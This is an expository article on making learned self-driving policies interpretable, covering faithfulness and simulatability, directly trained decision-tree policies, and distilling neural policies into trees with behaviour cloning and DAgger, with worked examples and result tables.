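# Readable rules for learned driving policies, and whether they make a car's behaviour predictable

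## What readable, faithful and predictable mean for a driving policy

A self-driving car must turn sensor measurements into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers have traditionally done this with a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. In many newer systems, a neural network learns most of that chain from recorded driving. The resulting function, from the car's inputs to an action or a planned path, is a learned driving policy. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so researchers have looked for ways to express its decisions in a form people can read: a decision tree, a program, a set of named concepts such as "pedestrian on the crossing", or a sentence giving a reason.

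People usually hope that someone who reads the rule will know what the car will do. That hope involves several properties, and a rule can have some without the others, but researchers use the terms for them loosely. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021), a survey, uses "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) notes that policy interpretability has no clear definition.

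### What goes in, what comes out, and what the parameters tell a reader

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible inputs to a driving policy: camera images, laser and radar measurements, the car's own motion, detailed maps, route commands and natural language. The output may be steering and throttle values, or a trajectory, meaning the sequence of future positions for the car to follow.

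How readable a rule is depends heavily on whether its inputs are images or named numbers. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo takes the four most recent images from each of four cameras, the car's past path and a text prompt, and it outputs written reasoning followed by a trajectory. Highway-Env, a simple driving simulator, can instead supply a table of nearby traffic, which *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes as having one row per vehicle and columns for position, speed, heading and lane. The gap to the car ahead can be calculated from the table with one subtraction, but the images don't give it as a number. A network that works from images may compute something like the gap internally, or it may react to how large a bumper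 looks in the frame, and ordinary driving can look the same either way.

A policy π gives a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each situation s. Some policies give probability 1 to a single action in each situation. Others choose among actions at random, according to these probabilities, so someone who knows the policy completely can still predict only how likely the car is to brake.

*TerraTransfer* (2026) describes the standard training recipe, in which the network first learns to imitate on the order of hundreds of thousands of hours of logged human driving and is then fine-tuned. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers it uses to multiply and add its inputs, and no step produces a rule in words.

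A tiny example shows why the parameters themselves are poor reading. Kohler and colleagues print a whole policy for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The policy computes three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
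- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Anyone can run this policy with a calculator. Near the valley floor, at p = −0.5, a car rolling right at v = 0.01 gets scores of −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. Rolling left at v = −0.01, it gets 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. The policy apparently pushes in whichever direction the car is already rolling, which is a sensible way to build up swing. No single coefficient shows this pattern, so a reader has to try inputs to find it.

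That is easy with nine numbers. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in driving models, covers Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a version of Alpamayo. The "10B" conventionally means about ten billion parameters. At one multiplication a second, a person would need over 300 years to use each parameter once for a single decision.

### One braking rule, four properties

The rule *if the gap to the car ahead is under 20 m and closing, brake* is short enough to hold in mind. Adding "otherwise, drive at the set speed" makes it a complete policy for following another car.

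This rule might be readable by a person, faithful, or simulatable, and the car might be predictable. These are four separate properties. The rule is faithful if it reflects what actually produces the car's braking, and simulatable if a person can work out the action by hand from the inputs. The car is predictable if an observer can correctly anticipate its behaviour in situations not yet seen.

Suppose an engineer watches a car with a camera-based policy for a week and writes down the rule that it brakes when the vehicle ahead slows down. The rule is readable, but the network responds to brake lights. In ordinary traffic the rule matches the car's behaviour nearly all the time, because brake lights come on when vehicles slow down. If a van with broken brake lights slows down ahead, the rule predicts that the car will brake, but it does not.

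Now suppose the rule does act, but as one line among three thousand. Each line has its own threshold for some combination of speed, slope, rain and type of vehicle ahead, and earlier lines override later ones. The car follows the list exactly, so the list is faithful, and any single line is readable. But a person could not find the line that applies in time to predict what the car will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a model's raw weights, which are by definition a perfectly faithful account of the model, though hardly anyone can simulate it from them.

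Under the two-line version, a car with a set speed of 15 m/s comes up behind a lorry driving at 13 m/s. When the gap shrinks to 20 m, the car brakes. Within a second or so the speeds match, the gap stops closing, and the condition for braking no longer holds. The car therefore accelerates towards 15 m/s, the gap starts closing again, and the car brakes again. Someone who had read the rule would probably have expected the car to slow down and settle in behind the lorry, but it keeps braking and accelerating, which jerks the passengers. Each step is easy to compute, but the pattern only appears when someone runs the steps in sequence against the movements of another vehicle.

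A driving policy can be predictable without a readable or faithful rule to describe it. A commuter who has ridden for months in a car driven by the same opaque network may anticipate it very well. Drivers also anticipate one another every day, although humans have none of the kinds of transparency people ask of models, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

### General rules, single reasons and summaries

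The braking rule is global because it fixes the action for every input. A model like Alpamayo instead gives a reason for one decision, such as "braking because the car ahead is close". The reader has to infer the general rule, including how small the gap must be, whether the car would have braked if the gap had been steady, and whether the same applies to a bicycle. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes global interpretability, which is knowing what patterns are present in general, from local interpretability, which is knowing the reasons for a specific decision. The paper suggests that detecting bias may call for the global kind, while someone who wants one decision justified needs the local kind.

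A local account can be correct for its own case but misleading about the next. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argued that most methods then available would at best give explanations that are "locally reliable but globally misleading". *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines a local account slightly more strictly, requiring it to cover small changes to the input as well. For the reason stated above, that would mean knowing what the car would do if the gap were two metres longer.

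True explanations of every individual decision can still miss what an inspector wants to know, such as how often a policy does something. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a music service that answers a tenth of all requests with the same song. No single choice looks wrong, but the song is played too often. Its driving example is a robotaxi fleet that brakes unnecessarily hard near cyclists. The paper defines a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a number to a policy. For the robotaxis, this could be the average probability of hard braking over a fixed set of scenes with a cyclist alongside. That number would measure the car's habit but would not provide a rule for it.

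The rules that make up a policy also differ from a summary of it, because only the summary can be wrong about what the policy does. In Mountain Car, "push whichever way the car is rolling" is a summary of the policy. At p = −0.5 and v = −0.005, the car is rolling slowly left, but the three scores are 0.24, −0.64 and 0.39, and the policy pushes right. The summary is easier to remember than the formulas, and most readers would prefer it, but it is wrong in this case.

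A readable program can be the driving policy itself or a summary of it, depending on what drives the car. Kohler and colleagues obtain their programs by distillation, which means training a simpler model to copy the choices of a trained neural network. If the program drives the car, any copying mistakes become part of the car's behaviour. If the network drives and the program is kept for inspection, the program is a summary, and its worth depends on its fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the network. A decision tree trained directly, with no network to copy, avoids this problem. Written reasons may also not match how the car drives. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the component that generates the path in Alpamayo as using the images, the past motion and the prompt as well as the written reason. This design does not force the path to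 follow the reason.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton split "transparent" into three senses, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by them. Simulatability means that a person can take the model's inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it converges to a unique solution.

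The braking rule meets the first two criteria, because its only inputs are a distance and whether that distance is shrinking, and a person can apply it in seconds. Whether it has algorithmic transparency depends on how the 20 m threshold was chosen. If a learning procedure found it, an engineer might want to know whether retraining on next year's data would give 20 m again or a different value, such as 35 m.

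Simulatability bears most directly on predicting a car. It can mean that a person can work out a single action or that they can understand the whole policy, which can be much harder. A decision tree ten levels deep can contain 1,023 tests, but working out one action takes only ten of them. Kohler and colleagues therefore use both the time a computer needs to produce one action and the size of the whole policy in bytes as proxies for human effort. "Reasonable time" also depends on the person, since a crash investigator may have weeks and a pedestrian at the kerb has about a second.

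A policy's form is therefore a weaker guide to its readability than people tend to assume. Lipton argues that rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also mislead, because each weight in a linear model seems meaningful on its own but may depend on which other features are included. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can flip from positive to negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

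### Faithful against plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a distinction about language software that also applies to cars. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. A separate text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful. In their view, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal weight, such as when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending. An official who approves a car because of its well-phrased reasons would be in much the same position.

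People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who judge an explanation's quality are judging its plausibility, because anyone who could already see how the model works would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users do their jobs better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system reached them.

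They also warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified, using the attention weights inside language models as their example. For a tree that the car executes directly, this warning seems to matter less for the branches than for the inputs. If a neural network estimates the "gap" from images, the car can follow the branch exactly while the 20 m gap it acts on is the distance to a vehicle in the next lane.

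Probably no summary can be strictly faithful, since a summary leaves things out and some input will expose the omission. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and region of inputs. For example, a braking rule might describe a policy well on dry motorways but badly in rain, which would be useful to know. There is no settled way to measure the degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and their indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

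### The question as a test

Much of this can be measured by how often a person who has read the rule, or a machine applying it, correctly predicts the car's action in a new situation.

In the basic test, which Doshi-Velez and Kim called forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For driving, the person would predict what the car will do, not what it should do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a variant called counterfactual simulation, which can be used for explanations that state a reason. The person sees one situation, the model's output and the explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered situation. For example, a person told that the car braked 15 m behind another car "because the car ahead is close" might have to predict what it would do at 25 m.

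Chen and colleagues turned this into a score. Let C* be the set of new situations in which the explanation lets the reader infer some answer. For each situation x′ in C*, let h(x′) be the reader's inference and o(x′) the model's actual output. Then

precision = (number of x′ in C* with h(x′) = o(x′)) / |C*|.

Precision counts only the situations where the explanation specifies an action. Without its "otherwise" clause, the braking rule would specify nothing for a red light on an empty road, so that case would not lower its precision. A narrow rule can therefore score very well, so it helps to report how much a rule covers alongside how often it is right.

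The score also needs a baseline. Cars aren't braking most of the time, so a reader who always answers "no braking" will score well on a random sample of moments. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) handles this by asking for each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise compares accuracy with that of a predictor given no explanation. Suppose a rule gives a definite answer for 120 new scenes, and readers who have the rule get 108 right, or 90%. If people without it get 102 right, or 85%, the rule has added five percentage points.

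When the policy outputs a trajectory, a prediction of it counts as right if it falls within a chosen tolerance. A common measure is average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between corresponding points of two trajectories. This can make a prediction look better than it is, because a path that is half a metre off on average may still pass on the wrong side of a parked bicycle.

It also matters who makes the prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a human or a language model standing in for one. Testing both a program and people on the same scenes helps locate a failure. If a program that applies the rule mechanically predicts 99% of the actions correctly and people predict 70%, the rule matches the car but people have trouble using it. If the program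 also gets 70%, the rule describes the car poorly, even if it is easy to read. High scores from both don't prove that the rule is faithful, because two policies can agree on every test scene and still choose their actions for different reasons. The brake-light network and the 20 m rule, for example, agree until the van with dead bulbs appears.

Designers of tests of how well readers predict a car also have to choose whether to give the gap as a number, which is how the rule uses it, or to show the view through the windscreen. Readers shown the view may mistake an 18 m gap for 25 m and predict the wrong behaviour even though they applied the rule correctly.

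## Training a driving policy that is itself a decision tree

Training a decision tree directly avoids the errors that arise when a tree is made to copy another policy, but finding a good tree is hard. Engineers don't know which thresholds to write by hand for a task such as smoothing traffic on a busy ring road, so they would like a training procedure to find them.

The usual way to train a driving policy is reinforcement learning. The policy drives in a simulator, which returns a numerical reward after each step, and a training program adjusts the policy's parameters to increase later rewards. For a neural network, the program calculates a gradient, which is how much the output would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then changes each parameter a little in the direction that should raise the reward.

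### Why a threshold is hard to train

Each internal node of a decision tree compares an input with a threshold and branches left or right, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the action. Suppose one node is the rule "brake if the gap is under 20 m", and the car braked at 15 m when it should have kept going. The threshold should come down. But lowering it from 20 m to 19.9 m doesn't change what the car does at 15 m, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the threshold. The gradient stays zero until the threshold reaches 15 m, where the action flips. Choosing which input a node tests is also awkward, because no setting lies halfway between testing the gap and testing the speed. *SPOT* (2025), which looks for tractable methods, calls optimising tree policies notoriously difficult.

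One way round this is to make the tests soft. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, start from a soft tree in which each node computes

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b))).

Here x is the list of inputs, w holds one weight per input, b sets the threshold and α sets how steep the change is. The result y lies between 0 and 1, and the tree treats it as the probability of going left. A tree with three nodes and four leaves, whose leaves hold the values p₁ to p₄, then outputs the mixture

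p₁y₁y₂ + p₂y₁(1 − y₂) + p₃(1 − y₁)y₃ + p₄(1 − y₁)(1 − y₃).

This expression changes smoothly with its parameters, so ordinary gradient training works. But it's hard to read as a rule, because every node uses a weighted combination of all the inputs and every leaf contributes to every action.

Earlier researchers trained a soft tree and hardened it once, at the end. They kept only the largest weight in each node and made α infinite, which turns the smooth curve into a step. The hardened tree can behave quite differently from the one they trained. For example, with the input [0.2, 3], a soft node with weights [2, 1], b = 1 and α = 1 computes 0.4 + 3 − 1 = 2.4, which gives a 92% chance of going left. After hardening, the node uses only the first input, computes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and goes right. In a simulated lane-keeping task, hardening lowered a soft tree's average score from 464.7 to −43,526.

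### Hardening the tree at every step

Paleja and colleagues' method, Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, hardens the tree every time it produces an action during training. The reward therefore always reflects the hard tree's performance, and the tree doesn't need to be converted afterwards.

The paper's example uses the same node and the input [2, 3]. The program first picks a variable by applying a softmax to the sizes of the weights, 2 and 1. A softmax turns numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, here 0.73 and 0.27. The program replaces the larger share with 1 and the other with 0, then multiplies the original weights by these values, which leaves [2, 0]. The node now computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the sigmoid (the formula for y above) gives 0.95.

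The program then rounds the probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 to 1 and 0, so the decision goes left. The rounded node is equivalent to a plain test that goes left if the first input is above b/w = 0.5.

Both choices involve a jump, which would normally wipe out the gradient. The method gets past this with the straight-through trick, which computes each choice as

h = h_hard + h_soft − stop(h_soft).

The "hard" term is the rounded choice, the "soft" term is the set of shares before rounding, and "stop" makes the program treat its contents as a constant when it calculates gradients. The soft terms cancel numerically, so the car acts on the hard choice. The hard term and the constant contribute nothing to the gradient, so the program trains the policy using only the slope of the soft term.

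Suppose going left in the example earned a poor reward. A small change in b would not alter the hard decision, but the sigmoid still has a slope of about 0.045 at 3, so the program raises b slightly. If this keeps happening, b passes 4 and the same input goes right. By then the test is "go left if the first input is above 2". Training also keeps adjusting the weight on the second input, even though that input currently plays no part in the decision. If that weight becomes larger than the first, the node switches to testing the second input.

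But this gradient belongs to a smoother function than the one the car runs, so it may sometimes point the wrong way. Whether the trick works well enough has to be tested, and the details seem to matter a lot. Paleja and colleagues also tried Gumbel-Softmax, a widely used alternative that adds random noise to the weights before the softmax. In lane keeping, this change lowered the average for one version of their tree from 458.5 to −560.6.

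The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, still uses a neural network to estimate future rewards, but that network plays no part in driving once training ends.

### A small formula at each leaf

A steering angle can take any value in a range. If each leaf held one fixed number, a tree with 16 leaves could steer at no more than 16 angles. Paleja and colleagues therefore put a linear formula at each leaf, which multiplies a few inputs by learned weights and adds constants. The designer sets how many inputs each formula can use, and training picks which ones, again with the straight-through trick. During training, the program draws each action at random from a bell curve around the formula's value, so the tree tries different actions. Once deployed, the tree outputs the formula's value, so the same inputs always give the same action.

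A tree with 16 leaves has 15 tests. When each leaf formula uses two inputs to set one action, the authors count three parameters per test and five per leaf, 125 in total. A person can work out an action by making four comparisons and then doing one short sum.

The only branch that the authors put into words comes from Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the policy has to land a spacecraft. In plain English, it reads roughly as follows:

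*If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the craft's angular velocity is above zero, set the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5.*

At an angle of 0.1, that gives 0.41 for the main engine and 0.48 for the side engines. When the craft is level, it gives 0.2 and −0.5. Anyone can do this arithmetic, so the branch is simulatable. It's much harder to tell from the branch where the craft will be three seconds later, or why the multiplier is 9.8 and not 5. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that continuous outputs such as a steering angle may not mean much to end users without further processing.

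A branch for driving would have the same form, but its inputs might be harder to understand. In the paper's ring-road tasks, the inputs include the position and speed of every vehicle on the road. A branch could therefore set the car's acceleration from the speed of vehicle 7 and the position of vehicle 12, and a passenger could check the arithmetic and still not know why vehicle 12 matters.

### How well the trees drive

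Paleja and colleagues tested the trees on four simulated driving tasks. In lane keeping, the policy steers along a curving lane for at most 500 steps and earns up to one point per step for staying near the centre. In the other three tasks, it controls one car among simulated human drivers, and the reward depends on how closely the average speed of all vehicles matches a target. Two of these tasks use ring roads with 21 other vehicles, and one of the two has multiple lanes and adds lane changes. The third uses a figure-8 road, which crosses itself in the middle, with 13 other vehicles.

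The score for each kind of policy is the average of five training runs. The table compares the best ordinary neural network with the best tree whose leaf formulas use at most three inputs. Parameter counts are in brackets.

| Task | Inputs | Best sparse tree | Best network | Tree against network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 12 | 458.5 (125) | 478.2 (69,377) | −4.1% |
| Single-lane ring | 44 | 121.9 (125) | 121.8 (151) | +0.1% |
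| Multi-lane ring | 66 | 1280.8 (269) | 1239.5 (3,266) | +3.3% |
| Figure-8 | 28 | 1088.6 (125) | 1104.3 (73,473) | −1.4% |

So the trees perform roughly as well as the networks. The single-lane ring is weak evidence, because nearly every method that trained properly scored between 120 and 123. The gap in the figure-8 is smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. In lane keeping, the tree is probably a little worse.

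The paper's abstract claims more than this, with gains of up to 33% over other methods in driving. That number apparently comes from the multi-lane ring, where the tree scored 1280.8 and the three networks averaged 965.9. The smallest network, with 221 parameters, scored 646.4. The largest, with 83,458, scored 1011.9, but its standard error of 141.3 suggests that some of its five training runs went badly. The middle one, with 3,266, scored 1239.5 with a standard error of 4.2. Someone choosing between a tree and a network would presumably use the best network, and the tree scored 3.3% higher than that one. The gain is probably real, since the tree's standard error was 7.7.

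The paper also emphasizes that its trees need 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the networks. This is true of the largest networks, but in lane keeping a network with 127 parameters scored 474.7, better than the 125-parameter tree. Lane keeping apparently doesn't need many parameters in either a tree or a network, and the tree's advantage there is that people can read it. The trees compare better in the multi-lane ring and the figure-8, where networks of about the same size did much worse.

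Forcing the tests to be hard seems to lower performance very little. The fairest comparison is between soft and hard trees whose leaves hold formulas over all the inputs. The hard trees scored 476.6 against the soft trees' 469.7 in lane keeping, and 1248.6 against 1243.8 in the multi-lane ring. They scored lower in the figure-8, 994.1 against 1010.9, but that difference is well within the noise.

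### Tree size against performance

Designers can make these trees more capable by adding leaves or by letting each leaf formula use more inputs. Either change makes the tree harder to read.

In lane keeping, trees with 16 leaves scored 374.2 when each leaf held a fixed number, 437.6 when it held a formula with one input, and 458.5 with two inputs. With all 12 inputs they scored 476.6, nearly matching the best network, but each leaf held a 12-term formula. In the figure-8, however, the score peaked at two inputs per formula and fell to 994.1 with all 28, perhaps because the larger formulas were harder to train.

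In Lunar Lander, making a tree very readable can lower its score. Trees with eight leaves averaged 190.1 with one input per formula, 258.4 with two and 300.5 with all eight inputs. A score above 200 counts as a successful landing. The paper's example branch, quoted above, comes from a tree with one input per formula, the kind that falls slightly short of that mark on average. Increasing the number of leaves from 2 to 32 had a weaker effect than adding inputs.

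A designer can sometimes use a tree with fewer leaves by letting the formula at each leaf use more inputs. In a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, trees with eight leaves and one input per leaf, four leaves and two inputs, and two leaves and three inputs all got the maximum score of 1000. Paleja and colleagues say it is unclear how formula size and tree depth affect interpretability, which makes both settings hard to choose.

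In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), an extended version of the work, Paleja, Chen and colleagues prove that a large enough tree can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof puts no limit on the number of leaves, so it doesn't guarantee a readable tree for any particular driving task. The researchers expect that harder environments may need larger trees, which end users would struggle to interpret.

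### Why these tasks suit a tree

The driving tasks leave out much of what makes driving hard. The simulator gives the policy between 12 and 66 numbers, including the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles, so the policy never has to find a car in an image. In the ring and figure-8 tasks, it receives the state of every vehicle on the road, which no real car could observe. There are no pedestrians, and each policy learns a single task on a single road layout. The 2023 version uses simulated stretches of two American highways, but it still gives the policy 19 numbers and no camera images. The authors also used a tree to control one of 14 small physical robots on a figure-8 course, but they present this as a demonstration and report no scores.

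A tree that tested individual pixels would not give a readable rule, because no single pixel means "car ahead". Engineers would need a perception system to turn images into distances and speeds before they could use one of these trees on the road, and the tree would also act on that system's errors.

These trees also have no memory of earlier steps, so they can't follow a rule such as "once you start braking, keep braking until the gap reaches 30 m" unless someone adds an input that records whether the car is already braking. Such a rule could prevent the stop-start driving behind the lorry in the earlier example.

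### Tree policies since 2022

Several later methods also train the tree itself. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) describes SYMPOL, which is probably the best developed of them. SYMPOL also uses the straight-through trick, and each of its nodes tests one input against one threshold throughout training. Its leaves are simpler than those of Paleja and colleagues because each holds a fixed action rather than a formula. Fixed actions make a branch easier to read, but a tree with 25 leaves could produce at most 25 steering angles.

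Much of Marton and colleagues' work went into keeping training stable. Changing a test near the top of a tree can send many situations down different paths, so one update can disrupt the whole policy. This is worse in reinforcement learning, because the policy's behaviour determines which situations come next. Their method, SYMPOL, therefore collects short stretches of simulated experience between updates at first, and longer ones as the policy improves. It also averages gradients over larger batches. The resulting trees have about 50 nodes on average, and Marton and colleagues report that the trees perform about as well as neural networks on most of their benchmark tasks.

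SYMPOL is also convenient because it works with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without changes to the algorithm. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis that covers SYMPOL, the same approach can work with any gradient-based reinforcement-learning method. Designers could then try a tree wherever they would otherwise train a network.

*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) keeps the tree's tests soft instead of converting them to hard ones, and adds a penalty during training that pushes each node to rely mainly on a few inputs. The tree that people inspect is therefore the one that acts. But the small weights remain, so a reader who ignores them has only an approximate account of the policy. Paleja and colleagues had the same problem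 with a penalty on their leaf formulas. It pushed weights close to zero but not to zero, so every input stayed in the formula.

Size also remains a problem. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, observe that trees extracted from trained policies are often still too complex for people to understand. Their procedure proposes cuts to a tree, then runs the policy again after each one and measures its reward and readability, so a designer can see how each cut affects them. They report consistent gains in readability with little loss of performance on standard control benchmarks.

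Other researchers learn short programs instead of trees. *DiPRL* (2026) does this with a small programming language. It warns that if the best strategy needs something the language lacks, such as a loop or a reference to earlier moments, training may settle on a readable but worse program.

Handling camera input is probably the biggest gap between this research and a real car. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier tree methods needed people to design the inputs by hand or worked only with structured data. It proposes removing these limits with vision-language models, which process both images and text. Most of the evidence that directly trained trees can drive still seems to come from Paleja and colleagues' simulations, where the inputs were exact numbers.

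## Copying a neural driving policy into rules

Training a tree directly means searching for good driving and a readable form at the same time. Many developers already have a neural network that drives well, so they can fit a tree to the network's choices instead. This avoids the zero-gradient problem, because the fitting program doesn't have to use a reward to work out which way to move a threshold. It uses a table of situations and the network's action in each, and good algorithms for fitting trees to tables have existed since the 1980s.

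*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives another reason to expect copying to work. It builds on the idea that neural networks beat simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better policies. If that is right, a decision tree may be able to represent a good policy that nobody could have found by training the tree directly.

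### Recording the network's choices

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The network drives in a simulator, and a program records the inputs and the network's action at every step. CART, a standard algorithm, then fits a decision tree to the records. It tries each input with many thresholds, keeps the test that best separates the recorded actions, and repeats this within each branch. If the network braked in nearly all the records with a gap under 19.6 m and in few of the others, the tree's first test will probably be whether the gap is under 19.6 m.

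The tree doesn't need the same inputs as the network. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that played the video game Pong from images, but gave their tree seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. Engineers could record a camera-based network's choices and fit a tree that predicts them from the gaps and speeds in the simulator. Such a tree can't respond to anything that appears in the images but not in the numbers, such as brake lights.

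A bigger problem is that the records only cover situations the network gets into. A good lane-keeping network stays near the centre, so hardly any records show a car about to leave the lane. When the copy drives, a small steering error takes it towards the edge, where its rules are little better than guesses, and it may steer further out.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) copied a human player's steering in a racing game into a linear formula. The track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. Recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because most of the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., their copy of an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the records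 contained no examples of getting unstuck.

### Letting the copy drive

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which also collects records while the copy is driving. For a tree, it works like this:

1. The network drives, and the program fits a first tree to its choices.
2. The tree drives. For every situation it reaches, the program records what the network would have done there.
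3. The program adds these records to the earlier ones and fits a new tree to all of them.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the program keeps the tree that does best in tests.

The records now include the bad situations that the tree's driving leads to, along with the network's actions for recovering from them. DAgger suits distillation well because a network can label millions of situations quickly, whereas in the racing game a human had to supply the right answers, which is slow.

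In the racing game, each round added about 1,000 new records. After five rounds the copy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

Kohler and colleagues compared the methods on a much larger scale. They copied trained networks into trees, linear formulas and smaller networks, making about 40,000 copies in all. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots. The copies almost always matched the original networks on the simple tasks, but on average they did worse than the originals on the robots and on Atari games.

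### What 99% agreement guarantees

Suppose a copy agrees with the network in 99% of the situations on the network's own drives, and the car makes ten decisions a second, or 600 a minute. If disagreements were independent, the chance of a minute without any would be 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.24%, and the first would come after ten seconds on average. The car may then be somewhere the network would never have taken it, where the 99% figure no longer applies.

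Let ε be the copy's error rate on the network's drives and T the number of steps. The chance that the copy makes a mistake somewhere in the drive is at most Tε. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong, which can be up to T steps. This gives the bound that Ross and colleagues quote for behaviour cloning:

J(copy) ≤ J(network) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of a drive and each step costs between 0 and 1. For one minute at 99% agreement, T²ε is 600² × 0.01 = 3,600. Even the worst possible drive costs only 600, so the bound guarantees nothing. To bring the extra cost down to 6, the copy would have to agree with the network in 99.998% of situations.

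For DAgger, the bound is

J(copy) ≤ J(network) + uTε,

plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the error rate on the situations from all the rounds, including the copy's own drives. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost over the minute is about 6. If the network needs two seconds to recover from a bad action, u could be 20 and the bound 120. If the bad action puts the car in a ditch, no recovery is possible, u is about as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again.

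The error rate ε also won't necessarily be the same with DAgger as with behaviour cloning. DAgger collects more varied situations, so a small tree will probably make more errors on them.

Newer theory is more favourable to behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that its error can also grow in proportion to T if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation and training minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy for giving the expert's action a low probability. But the paper's main results assume that some setting of the copy's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. A tree with 16 leaves almost certainly can't do that for a network with 69,377 parameters, so the older bounds are probably a better guide for small trees.

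These bounds all describe worst cases, and the 0.24% figure is also pessimistic, because real disagreements cluster. Suppose the network brakes when the gap is under 20 m and the tree brakes when it is under 18.7 m. If the gap closes at 0.5 m/s, the two disagree for 2.6 seconds, or 26 decisions in a row, and may then agree for a long time. If all disagreements came in runs of this length, 99% agreement would mean about one run every four minutes, and nearly 80% of minutes would contain no disagreements.

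Many disagreements are also harmless, such as braking 1.3 m later behind a car that is barely getting closer. But sometimes a single disagreement changes the rest of the drive. If a light turns amber and the network would stop but the tree carries on, the tree's car spends the next minute in different traffic, even if the two policies would agree about everything it meets there.

### Copied trees in the driving tasks

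Paleja and colleagues used both methods to copy their largest networks in the four driving tasks described earlier. The table gives average scores, with the number of leaves in brackets.

| Task | Network | Plain copy | DAgger copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 478.2 | −359.0 (256) | 395.2 (16) |
| Single-lane ring | 121.7 | 123.2 (32) | 121.5 (16) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1011.9 | 503.2 (256) | 1249.4 (31) |
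| Figure-8 | 1104.3 | 831.1 (256) | 1113.8 (16) |

In lane keeping, the plain copy had 16 times as many leaves as the DAgger tree and scored 754 points less. More leaves let a tree reproduce the records in finer detail, but don't help where there are no records. The DAgger tree still scored 17% less than the network. This may be because each leaf holds a single steering angle, since the directly trained tree with the same kind of leaves scored no better, at 374.2.

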